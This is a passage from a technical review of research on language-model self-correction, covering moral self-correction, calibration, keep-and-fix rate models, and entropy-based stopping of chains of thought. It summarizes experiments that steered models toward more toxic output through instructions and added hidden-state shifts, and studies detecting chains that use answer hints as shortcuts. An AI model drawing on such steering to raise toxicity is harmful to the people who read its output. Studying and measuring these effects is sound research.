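Even a large gain would show only that the two quantities are related. Both change as the conversation goes on, so the classifier could do well just by recognizing which round came later. Liu and colleagues say in the 2024 paper that the causal relation between concepts and uncertainty is unclear, and in the revised paper they leave causal questions to future research.

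### Gains before the first correction

For the bias questions, accuracy improved in round 1 but not in rounds 2 to 5, when the model reviewed its answers. In round 1, the researchers attached the first instruction to the original question, so the model had no previous answer to correct. The gain shows that asking for an unbiased answer helps.

Another problem is that the researchers used only questions with ambiguous context, so the correct answer is always some version of "unknown". A model that had learned to give this answer to everything, regardless of context, would get a perfect score and could also have zero entropy and zero ECE. The full question set, BBQ, also includes contexts that settle the answer. On an equal mix of the two kinds, the same model would be right only half the time. The results therefore don't show whether a model has become fairer or has settled on a stock answer.

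Uncertainty also kept falling after performance had leveled off. Liu and colleagues suggest that a moderate reduction is enough to make the model's wording stable. If so, the rest of the reduction did not improve performance. Semantic entropy is also a strange measure of stable wording, since it is designed to ignore differences in wording.

Repetition could explain part of the later decline. Each round adds another of the model's answers to the conversation, so the model could assign an answer higher probability just because it has already given that answer several times.

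The calibration results don't show that self-correction works by reducing uncertainty. Liu and colleagues (2024) treat a smaller calibration error as a sign of better performance, but a model that forecasts a 50% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated if it rains on half the days, and its forecasts are still useless. For detoxification, they used the rank-calibration error, which would stay the same if every uncertainty score doubled. It therefore can't show that the model started out underconfident about its completions, or that its confidence later reached the right level.

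### Instructions to be toxic

If lower uncertainty makes answers better, uncertainty shouldn't fall in the same way when answers get worse. Liu and colleagues ran the detoxification task with the instructions reversed, asking for toxic completions and then for more toxic ones. The internal concept again settled into a stable state, but that state was more toxic than without any instruction.

For this experiment, the first version of the 2024 paper reported both the concept and uncertainty, but the revised version reports only the concept. In the first version, Liu and colleagues found that uncertainty also fell under toxic instructions, and they described the fall as independent of the kind of instruction. This is strong evidence against using lower uncertainty as a sign of moral improvement.

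In another run, the researchers gave toxic instructions only in rounds 2, 5 and 8. The concept became much more toxic as soon as a toxic instruction appeared, even after rounds of moral ones. They call the activated concept "irreversible", but this result suggests that it stays moral only as long as the instructions do. Their account of uncertainty in this run is unclear, because they write that the toxic instructions hindered the fall in uncertainty but also that certainty did not decrease.

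In *Explaining Intrinsic Moral Self-Correction with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee, Chang and colleagues (2025) measured the toxicity of the text itself in both directions. They tested six models, three of them versions of Zephyr. The table gives average toxicity for one of these, Zephyr-7B-beta, on a scale from 0 to 1. Round 0 is the completion before any request to revise it.

| Request | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
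|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less toxic | 0.238 | 0.105 | 0.088 | 0.079 | 0.078 |
| More toxic | 0.018 | 0.601 | 0.644 | 0.658 | 0.658 |

For both requests, toxicity changed most in round 1 and then leveled off, so a stable result after several rounds isn't necessarily a good one. The wording of the request also mattered. When the request for more toxic text didn't explicitly demand hate speech, personal attacks or profanity, toxicity rose only to 0.085 in round 1 and fell to 0.065 by round 4.

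### Changing the concept without the instruction

Lee and colleagues also tested causation, which Liu and colleagues could not do with their classifier. Lee's team measured how a request to revise changed the model's hidden states on each of 200 prompts and averaged the changes. They then added this average to the hidden states while the model answered other prompts that did not include a request to revise.

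The added numbers alone made the text less toxic or more toxic, depending on which request they came from. At their best settings, they reduced toxicity more than the written request did in all six models and increased it more in five. The researchers tried several layers and strengths and reported the strongest effect, which gave this method an advantage in the comparison. Still, the experiment is good evidence that the instruction works by moving hidden states in a particular direction.

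This supports the link from instruction to concept to output, but not the claim that the link works by reducing uncertainty. The researchers changed the hidden states and measured the output, and the change may have lowered uncertainty only as a side effect or not at all. A better test would reduce uncertainty without any instruction, for example by lowering the temperature. If a model completes a sentence with an insult 60% of the time and with a polite phrase 40% of the time, lowering the temperature would make the insult more likely.

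| | Insult | Polite phrase | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 60% | 40% | 0.673 |
| Instruction to be polite | 10% | 90% | 0.325 |
| Instruction to be insulting | 90% | 10% | 0.325 |
| No instruction, temperature of 0.18 | 90% | 10% | 0.325 |

In this example, lowering the temperature reduces entropy as much as the polite instruction does, but makes the insult more common. The instruction helps because it changes which completion is most likely.

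Evidence from real bias questions also suggests that instructions change the ranking. *Intrinsic Self-correction for Enhanced Morality* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2024) compared successful and failed corrections in a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. Across six kinds of bias, the correct answer had an average rank of 2.30 to 2.68 in the successful cases and 2.64 to 2.79 in the failed ones. The paper concludes that self-correction helps most when the correct answer already ranks at the top. But each question has only three options, so even in the successful cases the correct answer was usually second or third. If these are the ranks before correction, sharpening alone would have increased the probability of a wrong answer.

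The same study found that the internal changes were small. On a scale from 0 to 2, where lower is less toxic, the hidden states in the later layers ranged from about 0.98 at best to 1.03 at worst. On multiple-choice questions, the instructions made the model's attention heads more moral by this measure but its feed-forward layers less moral. The researchers therefore call moral self-correction superficial, and suggest that the instruction gives the model a shortcut to acceptable wording. However, Lee and colleagues' results show that a shift in hidden states can have a large effect on the text.

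Liu and colleagues varied uncertainty themselves in one experiment, though not during self-correction. In the first version of the 2024 paper, they fine-tuned GPT2-XL, an older model, on sentences meant to reduce gender bias. They compared two groups of 8,727 sentences, one that the model was relatively certain about and one that it was less certain about. Training on the more certain group reduced bias more. But the groups may have differed in other ways, such as how clearly the sentences were written, so certainty may not be the reason.

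### Reasoning tasks

Liu and colleagues left out reasoning tasks because researchers disagree about whether self-correction helps with them. Jie Huang, Xinyun Chen and colleagues (2023), for example, had found that models struggle to correct their own reasoning and sometimes do worse after trying. This omission matters because a request to check a calculation contains less information than a request to be less toxic, which indicates how the answer should change. A model asked to check a calculation has to work out whether the answer should change at all.

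Models can still correct their reasoning when they have a good way to check it. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on SAT problems, logic puzzles in which the solver sets each variable to true or false to make a formula true. As in Countdown, solutions are much easier to check than to find. For two of the models, the table compares results on these puzzles with results on multiple-choice questions from BBEH, a difficult reasoning test. Each change is a percentage of all the questions.

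| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, SAT | 34.6% | 65.0% | 32.5% | 2.1% |
| Mistral Large, BBEH | 27.8% | 26.5% | 8.5% | 9.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 75.6% | 93.6% | 17.9% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH | 35.0% | 34.5% | 12.8% | 13.3% |

The other three models improved on both tests, so self-correction doesn't always fail on multiple-choice reasoning. But across BBEH's task types, gains tended to be larger where answers were easier to verify (rank correlation 0.65). Two AI models rated how easy each task was to verify, so this figure is only a rough guide.

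Stav and colleagues measured accuracy, not uncertainty, so they didn't test Liu and colleagues' theory directly. Their results do suggest that improvement can also come from the task itself, which gives the model something to check its answer against. In moral self-correction, the instruction plays a similar role by stating the goal. A model can become more certain as it moves toward that goal, but the drop in uncertainty doesn't show whether the goal is good or whether the model has reached it.

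## When does self-correction make a model surer but not more accurate?

Repeated self-correction can make a language model more overconfident on factual questions, whether its accuracy rises or falls. Huang, Li and colleagues found this in *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) using MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. But in their moral tasks, calibration error fell along with uncertainty.

The researchers tested two small open models, Llama-2-7b-chat and an 8-billion-parameter Llama that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its reasoning model R1. In each round, the model wrote feedback on its answer and then a new answer. With simple prompts, Llama-2's accuracy fell over the rounds and its ECE rose. Falling accuracy raises an overconfident model's ECE even if its confidence doesn't change.

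The DeepSeek model is the more telling case, because its accuracy dipped at first and then rose. Yet its high-confidence answers were right less often in the fifth round than in the first. Both can happen if revision moves too many answers into the high-confidence group, as in this invented example with 100 questions:

| | At 90% confidence | At 50% confidence | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
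| Before | 17 of 20 right | 36 of 80 right | 53% | 0.05 |
| After | 42 of 60 right | 18 of 40 right | 60% | 0.14 |

Huang and colleagues (2025) attribute the overconfidence to self-bias, a model's tendency to favor its own earlier output. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) also proposes that models anchor on their previous answers, but leaves open whether this raises or lowers confidence.

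The direction of these changes is more informative than their size. Llama-2's ECE stayed below 0.7, and the DeepSeek model's was higher. An overconfident model can reach an ECE of 0.7 only if it gets at most 30% of the questions right, and guessing among four options would get 25%. Values near that level suggest that the answers were very poor or that confidence was measured poorly. ECE tended to be lower when the models reasoned step by step first, particularly for Llama-2.

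The paper is inconsistent about when to adjust the temperature to correct the overconfidence. The researchers tried adjusting it before the first revision, after the last one or after every round. According to the abstract, adjusting after every round works best, but according to the results and conclusion, a single adjustment at the end does. A single adjustment at the end is more plausible, since a temperature that suits the first answers may not suit the revised ones.

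*Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a model that trained on its own output for five rounds. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 57.3% to 56.7%, but accuracy on the 20% of questions where the model was most confident fell from 86.7% to 80.0%. Expected calibration error (ECE) changed little because average confidence was already 96.3% and had little room to rise. The paper attributes most of the change to a shift in temperature, which one adjustment per round could undo.

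### Keeping right answers and fixing wrong ones

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, explain how accuracy changes over many rounds with two rates. The keep rate $k$ is the probability that a correct answer is still correct after a revision. The fix rate $f$ is the probability that a wrong answer becomes correct. If accuracy is $a_{t-1}$ before round $t$, then afterwards it is

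$$a_t = k\,a_{t-1} + f\,(1-a_{t-1}).$$

Accuracy stops changing at the value $a^*$ for which $a^* = k a^* + f(1-a^*)$, so

$$a^* = \frac{f}{1-k+f}.$$

Subtracting the equation for $a^*$ from the one for $a_t$ gives $a_t - a^* = (k-f)(a_{t-1}-a^*)$. Each round therefore multiplies the distance to the limit by $k-f$, and after $t$ rounds

$$a_t = a^* + (k-f)^t\,(a_0 - a^*).$$

The table follows two models that both start at 80% accuracy and keep 95% of their correct answers in each round.

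| Round | Fixes 10% of errors | Fixes 30% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 1 | 78.0% | 82.0% |
| 2 | 76.3% | 83.3% |
| 5 | 72.6% | 85.1% |
| 10 | 69.3% | 85.6% |
| Limit | 66.7% | 85.7% |

Accuracy levels off in both cases, so stable performance after many rounds is not evidence that self-correction helped. The two rates don't measure confidence, and either model could become surer as its accuracy levels off.

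The limit doesn't depend on the starting accuracy. With the lower fix rate, a model that started at 50% would rise toward the same 67%. Revision lowers accuracy only when a model starts above its limit.

*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) gives a clear example from 29 open models. Llama-3.1-70B answered yes-or-no reading questions, and Llama-3.1-8B solved grade-school math problems. The two models fixed the same share of their errors but had opposite results. The limits in the last row follow from the formula.

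| | Llama-3.1-70B, reading | Llama-3.1-8B, math |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before | 89.3% | 17.4% |
| Share of correct answers lost | 5.4% | 19.1% |
| Share of errors fixed | 35.0% | 35.0% |
| Accuracy after one revision | 88.2% | 43.0% |
| Limit | 87% | 65% |

The larger model lost accuracy even though it kept far more of its correct answers, because it had few errors to fix. Across the study, revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 tests on the reading questions, 10 of 28 on the math problems and 9 of 26 on questions about cause and effect.

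Yang and colleagues tested their formula on eight models and eight sets of questions. They estimated the two rates from one round of revision, and the predicted accuracy stayed close to the measured accuracy over five rounds. When they changed the starting accuracy, the final accuracy stayed the same.

The formula assumes constant rates, which the researchers report was roughly true in their tests. This assumption can't hold exactly if some errors are easier to fix than others. Suppose half of a model's errors have a 60% chance of being fixed in each round and the other half can't be fixed. The fix rate is 30% in the first round but drops to 17% in the second, because most of the remaining errors can't be fixed.

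### Reasoning without feedback

The best-known negative result comes from Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They asked models to review their answers, write feedback and answer again. In a separate test, they used an answer key so that the model stopped revising as soon as its answer was right. The table gives accuracy on grade-school math (GSM8K) and common-sense questions (CommonSenseQA).

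| | Before | One round | Two rounds | With answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, math | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-4, math | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

The answer key raises the keep rate to 100%, so accuracy can't fall, and the formula's limit is 100% for any fix rate above zero. With this setup, even random guessing would eventually reach 100% on multiple-choice questions. Earlier studies had reported gains from this kind of setup, but those gains are little evidence of whether a model can tell when to stop.

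The wording of the request also affects how much accuracy falls. Llama-2-70b's accuracy on the math problems fell from 62.0% to 36.5% after two rounds of one prompt, but only to 41.5% with another. All five prompts in Zhang's comparison on the reading questions lowered average accuracy over 11 models. A neutral request lowered it the least, and forceful requests to change the answer mostly produced more new errors. For one of these models, Qwen2.5-7B, revision often reduced the probability of the correct answer.

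Newer results are more favorable to self-correction. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduced CorrectBench, which compares 11 correction methods on seven sets of questions. Self-Refine, in which a model critiques and rewrites its own answer, raised average accuracy by 5.3 points on GSM8K, 6.7 on harder math problems and 22.1 on GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions. DeepSeek-V3, which started with high accuracy, gained little from such methods.

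Each set contained only about 100 questions, and the largest gain, on GPQA, is suspect. Average accuracy on GPQA was 18.6% before correction, but its questions normally have four options, so guessing should get about 25%. The grader probably couldn't read some of the first answers because of their format.

### Repairing the format

A second answer can raise a model's score just by being readable when the first was not. In *The Calibration Floor*, Chen, Qu and Wang (2026) separated this effect from real changes of answer by splitting the total change in accuracy into three parts: changes where both answers were readable, gains where only the second was, and losses where only the first was.

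They identified 12 combinations of model and task with many unreadable answers, where changes in readability affected accuracy more than changes between readable answers did. They then took reasoning the models had already written and forced the models to state a readable answer at the end. Across 14 combinations, this removed a median of 71% of the difference between the total change and the change among readable answers.

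The same problem may explain why Llama-3.1-8B solved only 17.4% of the GSM8K problems before revision in Zhang's study, compared with 81.6% in CorrectBench. A difference that large more likely comes from the prompts, length limits or grading than from the model's ability. Much of the 25.5-point gain from revision may therefore come from repairing bad first attempts.

Chen and colleagues also tested two much larger models, Tencent's Hy3 and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B. Revision raised overall accuracy by up to 27.5 points, but in all five tests the net change in accuracy among readable answers was zero. These tests were smaller than the main ones, so they could have missed modest effects.

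### The errors that stronger models make

Strong models may gain less from self-correction because the errors they still make are harder to fix. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) gave three older models the same number of grade-school math problems, chosen for complexity, and asked each to correct its own errors.

| | Accuracy | Errors | Errors detected | Errors fixed | 95% interval for errors fixed |
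|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 30 | 56.7% | 16.7% | 6–35% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 148 | 10.1% | 29.1% | 22–37% |
| GPT-3.5 | 66.4% | 168 | 81.5% | 26.8% | 20–34% |

In what Li calls the accuracy-correction paradox, the most accurate model, DeepSeek, fixed the smallest share of its errors. Li suggests that this is because its errors are "deeper". Most of them came from misreading the problem or from faulty logic, while 62% of GPT-3.5's were calculation mistakes, which are easier to catch on a second look.

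The evidence for the paradox is thin. DeepSeek fixed 5 of 30 errors, the intervals overlap, and the models classified their own errors. Li also asked for corrections only where the answer was wrong, so the study has no keep rate and can't show whether revising every answer would help. The detection figures have a similar weakness, because a model that called every answer wrong would detect all its errors.

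An older result supports the idea that the difficulty lies in the questions. In *Learning From Mistakes Makes LLM Better Reasoner* (2023), GPT-4 fixed only 8.0% of its own errors on competition math but 37.5% of the errors made by the weaker LLaMA-2-70B. GPT-4's own errors were probably on harder problems, while many of LLaMA's were on problems GPT-4 could solve.

Stav and colleagues' results for more recent models are mixed. On open-answer questions from BBEH, Gemini 3 Pro Preview fixed 9% of its errors, while four weaker models fixed between 14% and 24% of theirs. On the multiple-choice questions it fixed 25%, near the top of the others' range of 11% to 27%, but a model can also fix a multiple-choice error by luck when it switches answers.

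Even a strong model can lose nearly as many correct answers as it gains when it corrects itself. On a multiple-choice test of expert knowledge, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 10.6% of its answers from wrong to right and 9.3% from right to wrong, so accuracy rose only from 34.2% to 35.4%. On the SAT puzzles, which are easy to check, Gemini 3 Pro Preview rose from 97% to 100% without losing any correct answers.

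### Detecting errors from internal confidence

To keep its correct answers and fix the wrong ones, a model needs some way to tell them apart. The token probabilities that produced an answer are a poor guide. A model that always writes its most likely next token gives each token it writes a higher probability than the alternatives, even when the answer is wrong.

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, looked for a second source of confidence inside the model. Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, answered 7,227 trivia questions and stated its confidence. The researchers then showed the model each answer and asked it whether that answer was correct and for a second answer. Accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%.

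The model was much better at recognizing correct answers than errors. It approved 98% of its correct answers, but also 68% of its wrong ones. It nearly always changed an answer it had flagged as wrong, and it also changed 27% of the wrong answers it had approved, which implies that it changed about half of its wrong answers. Only 28% to 40% of changed answers became correct.

The researchers used AUROC to measure how well different signals predicted these outcomes. AUROC is the probability that a signal ranks a random case of one kind above a random case of the other, so a useless signal scores 0.5. Among wrong answers, the original token probabilities scored 0.48 at predicting whether the model would approve the answer, while its stated confidence scored 0.74. A simple classifier scored 0.89 using the model's hidden states at the line break right after the answer, before any request to check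 it.

The same hidden states predicted which changed answers would become correct, but only weakly, with an AUROC of 0.61. Token probabilities and stated confidence together scored 0.48. The hidden states therefore contain some information about whether an error can be fixed, but far too little to identify the fixable errors reliably. When the researchers corrupted the answer's internal representation, restoring the states at the line break restored error detection, which is evidence that the model uses those states.

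Users of commercial models usually can't see hidden states and may have to rely on stated confidence. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) tested six models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on matching three exam answers to their writers' ages. For five of the six, stated confidence was unrelated or inversely related to correctness. Lee deliberately used answers whose style was misleading, and three texts are too few to establish how common this pattern is. Lee did not ask the models to revise their answers.

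Revising only some answers can help if the signal used to choose them is good enough. Zhang trained classifiers to decide when to revise based on features of the first answer, including its confidence. Revising every answer lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on the reading questions from 80.8% to 72.3%, but selective revision raised it to 86.0%. For Qwen3-Coder-30B on the questions about cause and effect, revising every answer raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, while selective revision left it at 56.1%. Zhang treats the results as exploratory because the surviving records aren't enough to confirm that every classifier was tested only on new questions.

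### Evidence from outside the model

If a model answers that Sydney is the capital of Australia, asking it to check can raise its confidence without giving it any new evidence. The request doesn't supply the missing fact or a reason to prefer Canberra, whereas a request for less toxic text states the goal.

Even outside moral tasks, some apparent self-correction comes from new information in the request for feedback. Huang and colleagues (2023) repeated an earlier experiment on writing under constraints, in which revision raised the score from 53.0% to 61.1%. The request for feedback described the task's requirements more fully than the first prompt did. When the researchers put those requirements in the first prompt, revision lowered the score from 81.8% to 75.1%.

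Correcting a missing fact or a faulty step may require outside evidence. The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* describes systems that get this evidence by running code or searching the web. For CorrectBench, Tie and colleagues ran one method, Reflexion, with and without outside tools. The table gives average accuracy over several models.

| | No correction | Reflexion without tools | Reflexion with tools |
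|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (multi-step factual questions) | 80.8% | 69.5% | 88.0% |
| CommonSenseQA | 80.0% | 63.9% | 82.2% |
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 67.6% | 89.9% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 75.1% | 65.0% | 81.4% |

The comparison probably overstates the value of tools, because Reflexion was designed to use them. Self-Refine, which uses no tools, did better on GSM8K and MATH than Reflexion did with them. In a separate test on 150 MATH problems, Reflexion raised accuracy from 68.5% to 72.8% even without tools.

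Outside evidence can improve both the keep rate and the fix rate. In another part of CorrectBench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet revised a mix of right and wrong answers. When it checked each answer with questions it had written, it fixed 40.8% of the errors and spoiled 7.5% of the correct answers. When it looked up outside sources, it fixed 47.1% and spoiled 4.5%. If these rates stayed constant, the accuracy limit would rise from 84% to 91%. However, the answers came from several models, and Claude may have found other models' errors easier to fix than its own.

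A tool or document can also mislead the model. CRITIC, another method that uses outside tools, lowered average accuracy on GSM8K from 86.5% to 77.5%. Tie and colleagues traced 22.0% of failed corrections on science and math questions to outdated or incorrect retrieved evidence.

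## Does falling entropy during reasoning show that the answer has been found?

Many language models work through a problem in writing, in a long chain of thought, before they answer. Their uncertainty about the answer usually falls as they reason. If this means that a model has found the answer, engineers could stop it there and save computing time. But the model may have settled on a wrong answer, or on one that its reasoning did not help produce.

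### Interrupting the chain of thought

To trace this uncertainty, researchers interrupt the model at intervals and ask for an answer. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, did so every 128 tokens by inserting a phrase such as "The answer is". They averaged the token entropy over the $m_i$ tokens of each trial answer:

$$H_i = \frac{1}{m_i}\sum_{j=1}^{m_i} H\bigl(p(\cdot \mid x, T_{1:i}, a_{i,<j})\bigr),$$

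where $x$ is the question, $T_{1:i}$ the reasoning so far and $a_{i,<j}$ the part of the trial answer already written. The model then continues its reasoning without the trial answer.

A model that has to answer before it has finished reasoning may repeat a placeholder, which looks like certainty. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) examined 134 cases in which repeated interruptions of a 7-billion-parameter model produced the same wrong answer. Two annotators found that the model had settled on a wrong value in only 24.6% of them. In 56.7% it had not yet converged on the answer it gave, and the other 18.7% came from the format of the request. Asking for the answer in two different ways can expose some placeholders. The two wordings produced the same answer 45% of the time early in the reasoning and 87% near the end.

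### An abrupt fall

Xu and colleagues traced a reasoning version of Qwen3-4B as it worked through 100 problems in coding, mathematics, science and logic. At first, entropy was high, accuracy was below 20%, and the model gave five or more different trial answers. Entropy then fell abruptly, and accuracy rose above 60% and leveled off. The model often wrote more than 30% of its text after it had reached the right answer.

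The averaging may exaggerate how abrupt the fall is, because the researchers first aligned the traces at the point where each one fell most steeply. Averaging even noisy, gradual declines this way would produce a drop at that point. But Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, also found a sharp transition in several model families, often within a single reasoning step.

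After entropy fell, accuracy was just above 60%, so nearly 40 of every 100 answers were still wrong. Accuracy stayed level with more reasoning.

### Stopping early

Xu and colleagues turned the fall into a stopping rule with CUSUM, a standard method for detecting a change in a series of measurements. From example traces they estimated how common each entropy value is before the fall ($f_0$) and after it ($f_1$). Each new measurement updates a score,

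$$S_i = \max\Bigl(0,\; S_{i-1} + \log\frac{f_1(H_i)}{f_0(H_i)}\Bigr),$$

and reasoning stops when the score reaches a threshold. If a low value is four times as common after the fall as before it, each one adds $\log 4$, or 1.39. With a threshold of 4, three low values in a row would stop the model, but a single one would not.

On three models and three sets of difficult mathematics and science questions, this rule lowered average accuracy from 64.3% to 63.1% and used about 10% fewer tokens. (The paper reports 11.1%, but the token counts it lists give 10.1%.) An earlier rule that stops at the first confident answer reached 59.8% accuracy, and one that stops when answers repeat reached 58.7%.

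Wang, McInerney and colleagues (2025), in *EAT*, avoid trial answers altogether. After each paragraph they insert the marker that ends the model's thinking and measure the entropy $E$ of the next token. They keep a running mean $M$ and variance $V$,

$$M \leftarrow (1-\alpha)M + \alpha E, \qquad V \leftarrow (1-\alpha)V + \alpha(E-M)^2,$$

with $\alpha$ around 0.2, and stop the reasoning when $V$ falls below a threshold. The rule therefore looks for stable entropy, not low entropy.

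One token can't capture all the uncertainty in an answer. A model that writes numbers digit by digit may split its probability between 142 and 157 yet put nearly all of it on 1 as the first digit. Even so, the method cut token use by 12% to 22% on MATH-500 and AIME 2025 without lowering accuracy. A small model can also take the measurements for a larger one, as a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model did for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

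The results were worse on GPQA-Diamond, a set of especially hard science questions. The method saved tokens there only when the researchers limited the test to questions that the model eventually got right more than 80% of the time, and identifying those questions requires an answer key. On questions the model couldn't solve, entropy never settled and the model used its whole token budget. On others, accuracy declined as the model kept reasoning, and the method stopped it too late or not at all.

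### Premature confidence

If entropy is low from the start, the reasoning may have no effect on the answer. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, cut each reasoning chain at eleven evenly spaced points, asked for several answers at each point and recorded how many matched the final answer. They computed the rank correlation between this agreement and the position in the chain. A correlation near 1 means confidence built up gradually, and they classed confidence as premature if the correlation was below 0.4.

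This correlation is an imperfect measure of timing. If agreement climbs from 90% to 100% in small steps, the correlation is 1 even though the model was nearly certain from the start. The correlation is low when agreement stays around 20% throughout, although the model was never confident.

The researchers tested two 32-billion-parameter models and had OpenAI's o3-mini count the logical flaws in each chain.

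| Average flaws per chain | Premature | Gradual |
|---|---|---|
| CommonSenseQA | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| GPQA | 2.78 | 2.50 |
| Law school admission test | 5.84 | 4.36 |
| MuSR (puzzles based on long stories) | 1.14 | 1.05 |

On MuSR, the difference was so small that it reversed at some cutoffs. On CommonSenseQA, the difference remained even among chains that ended in correct answers. With a cutoff of 0.5, 12.5% of the premature chains in that group had a flaw, compared with 3.7% of the gradual ones.

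The flaw counts contain mistakes. In one of the paper's examples, the question is which idea a man named James would dislike. The model reasoned that he would favor a "control model" and answered "manual". The paper presents this as a contradiction, but rejecting an option James would favor is consistent with a question about what he would dislike.

Gai and colleagues also trained models to become confident gradually. They used ordinary reinforcement learning on correct answers, but changed each chain's advantage $A$, the number that determines how strongly training encourages it, to

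$$\tilde A = A - \eta\sum_{k=1}^{6} w_k c_k, \qquad w = (0.5,\ 0.3,\ 0.1,\ -0.1,\ -0.3,\ -0.5).$$

Here $c_k$ is the share of correct trial answers at the $k$-th of six points, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the change. If the share rises evenly from 0 to 1, the sum is −0.7 and the chain gets a bonus. If the trial answers are all correct from the start, the sum is zero. According to the abstract, the method needs no external labels, but computing $c_k$ requires the correct answers.

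On a hard version of the Countdown puzzle, Qwen2.5-3B reached 61.1% accuracy with this method and 19.1% with ordinary training, though the figure for ordinary training is about 30% in an appendix. The method reduced the share of flawed chains from 93.5% to 45.5%. On an easier version, accuracy rose only from 79.2% to 81.4%. The method also gives partial credit to chains that reach the right answer midway and then lose it. When the researchers removed this credit by changing the advantage only for correct chains, the gain on the hard puzzles fell from 42 points to 24.

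### Timing and size

The size of a fall in entropy leaves out when the fall happened. Suppose a researcher collects five trial answers at each of five points in two chains:

| | Start | 25% | 50% | 75% | End | Total fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early certainty | 1.61 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.61 |
| Gradual certainty | 1.61 | 1.33 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.61 |

The total fall in entropy is the same, but in the chain that became certain early, the last three quarters of the reasoning didn't change the answer. The size of the fall also depends on the starting entropy. A model that goes from 0.50 to 0 on an easy question has a smaller fall than one that goes from 1.61 to 0.67 on a hard question, even though the second model is still undecided.

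*Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (Zhao, 2026) tested whether the shape of the fall in entropy predicts correctness better than its size, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 300 grade-school math problems. Chains in which entropy never rose from one step to the next were right 68.8% of the time, against 46.8% for the rest. The size of the total fall was almost unrelated to correctness (rank correlation −0.06), and the average fall was slightly larger for wrong answers (0.68 against 0.59). Still, 69 of the 221 chains without a rise ended in a wrong answer. This test also can't detect premature confidence, since entropy never rises in either chain in the table above.

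Cochran (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal*, repeated the test with four models on the full GSM8K and MATH-500 sets. With the same Qwen model, chains in which entropy never rose were again more accurate, by 9.6 percentage points on GSM8K and 27.5 on MATH-500. The size of the total fall in entropy was again almost uncorrelated with correctness on GSM8K (−0.02), but the correlation was 0.41 on the harder MATH-500. Zhao's finding that the size of the fall is uninformative therefore doesn't hold in general.

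Entropy at the last step distinguished right from wrong answers better than the no-rise test did in all eight combinations of model and question set. This comparison was partly circular, because Cochran used the same five samples to compute that entropy and to choose the answer. In a smaller run, scoring the chain's own answer instead lowered the AUROC of last-step entropy from 0.77 to 0.70, still well above the no-rise test's 0.54.

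### Easy questions

Early certainty can also mean that a question is easy. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to predict the final answers of two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS, from their hidden states. On MMLU-Redux, where most questions require only recall, the classifier predicted the answer well from the beginning of the reasoning. On GPQA-Diamond, its accuracy started much lower and rose gradually. Stopping the reasoning once the classifier was confident saved up to 80% of tokens on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy.

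Boppana and colleagues also found that the largest model settled on its answers earliest, probably because it already knew more of them. Gai and colleagues saw the same trend with size but interpreted it as larger models being more prone to premature confidence.

In Xu and colleagues' traces, entropy fell 30% to 34% of the way through the chain on easy problems and 52% to 56% on hard ones. Earlier falls went with higher accuracy, with correlations between −0.26 and −0.45 for the three models. This seems to conflict with Gai and colleagues' results, but each correlation appears to combine easy and hard problems. An invented example shows how that can mislead:

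| | Early fall | Late fall |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 72 of 80 right (90%) | 19 of 20 right (95%) |
| Hard questions | 6 of 20 right (30%) | 40 of 80 right (50%) |
| All questions | 78 of 100 right | 59 of 100 right |

Early certainty goes with higher accuracy overall, yet with lower accuracy among both the easy and the hard questions.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, partly controlled for difficulty by using only challenging mathematics problems. They gave the model hints that revealed the answer, and classed a chain as a shortcut if the model answered correctly with the hint but incorrectly without it. Confidence was high early in the shortcut chains and rose more gradually in the others. A measure based on answer entropy over the whole chain distinguished shortcut chains from the others with an AUROC of 0.78 when the hint was explicit and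 0.87 when it was hidden. Easy problems can't explain this result, because the model failed the shortcut problems without the hint. On coding problems with an explicit hint, the measure was less reliable, with an AUROC of 0.64.

### Revision at points of low confidence

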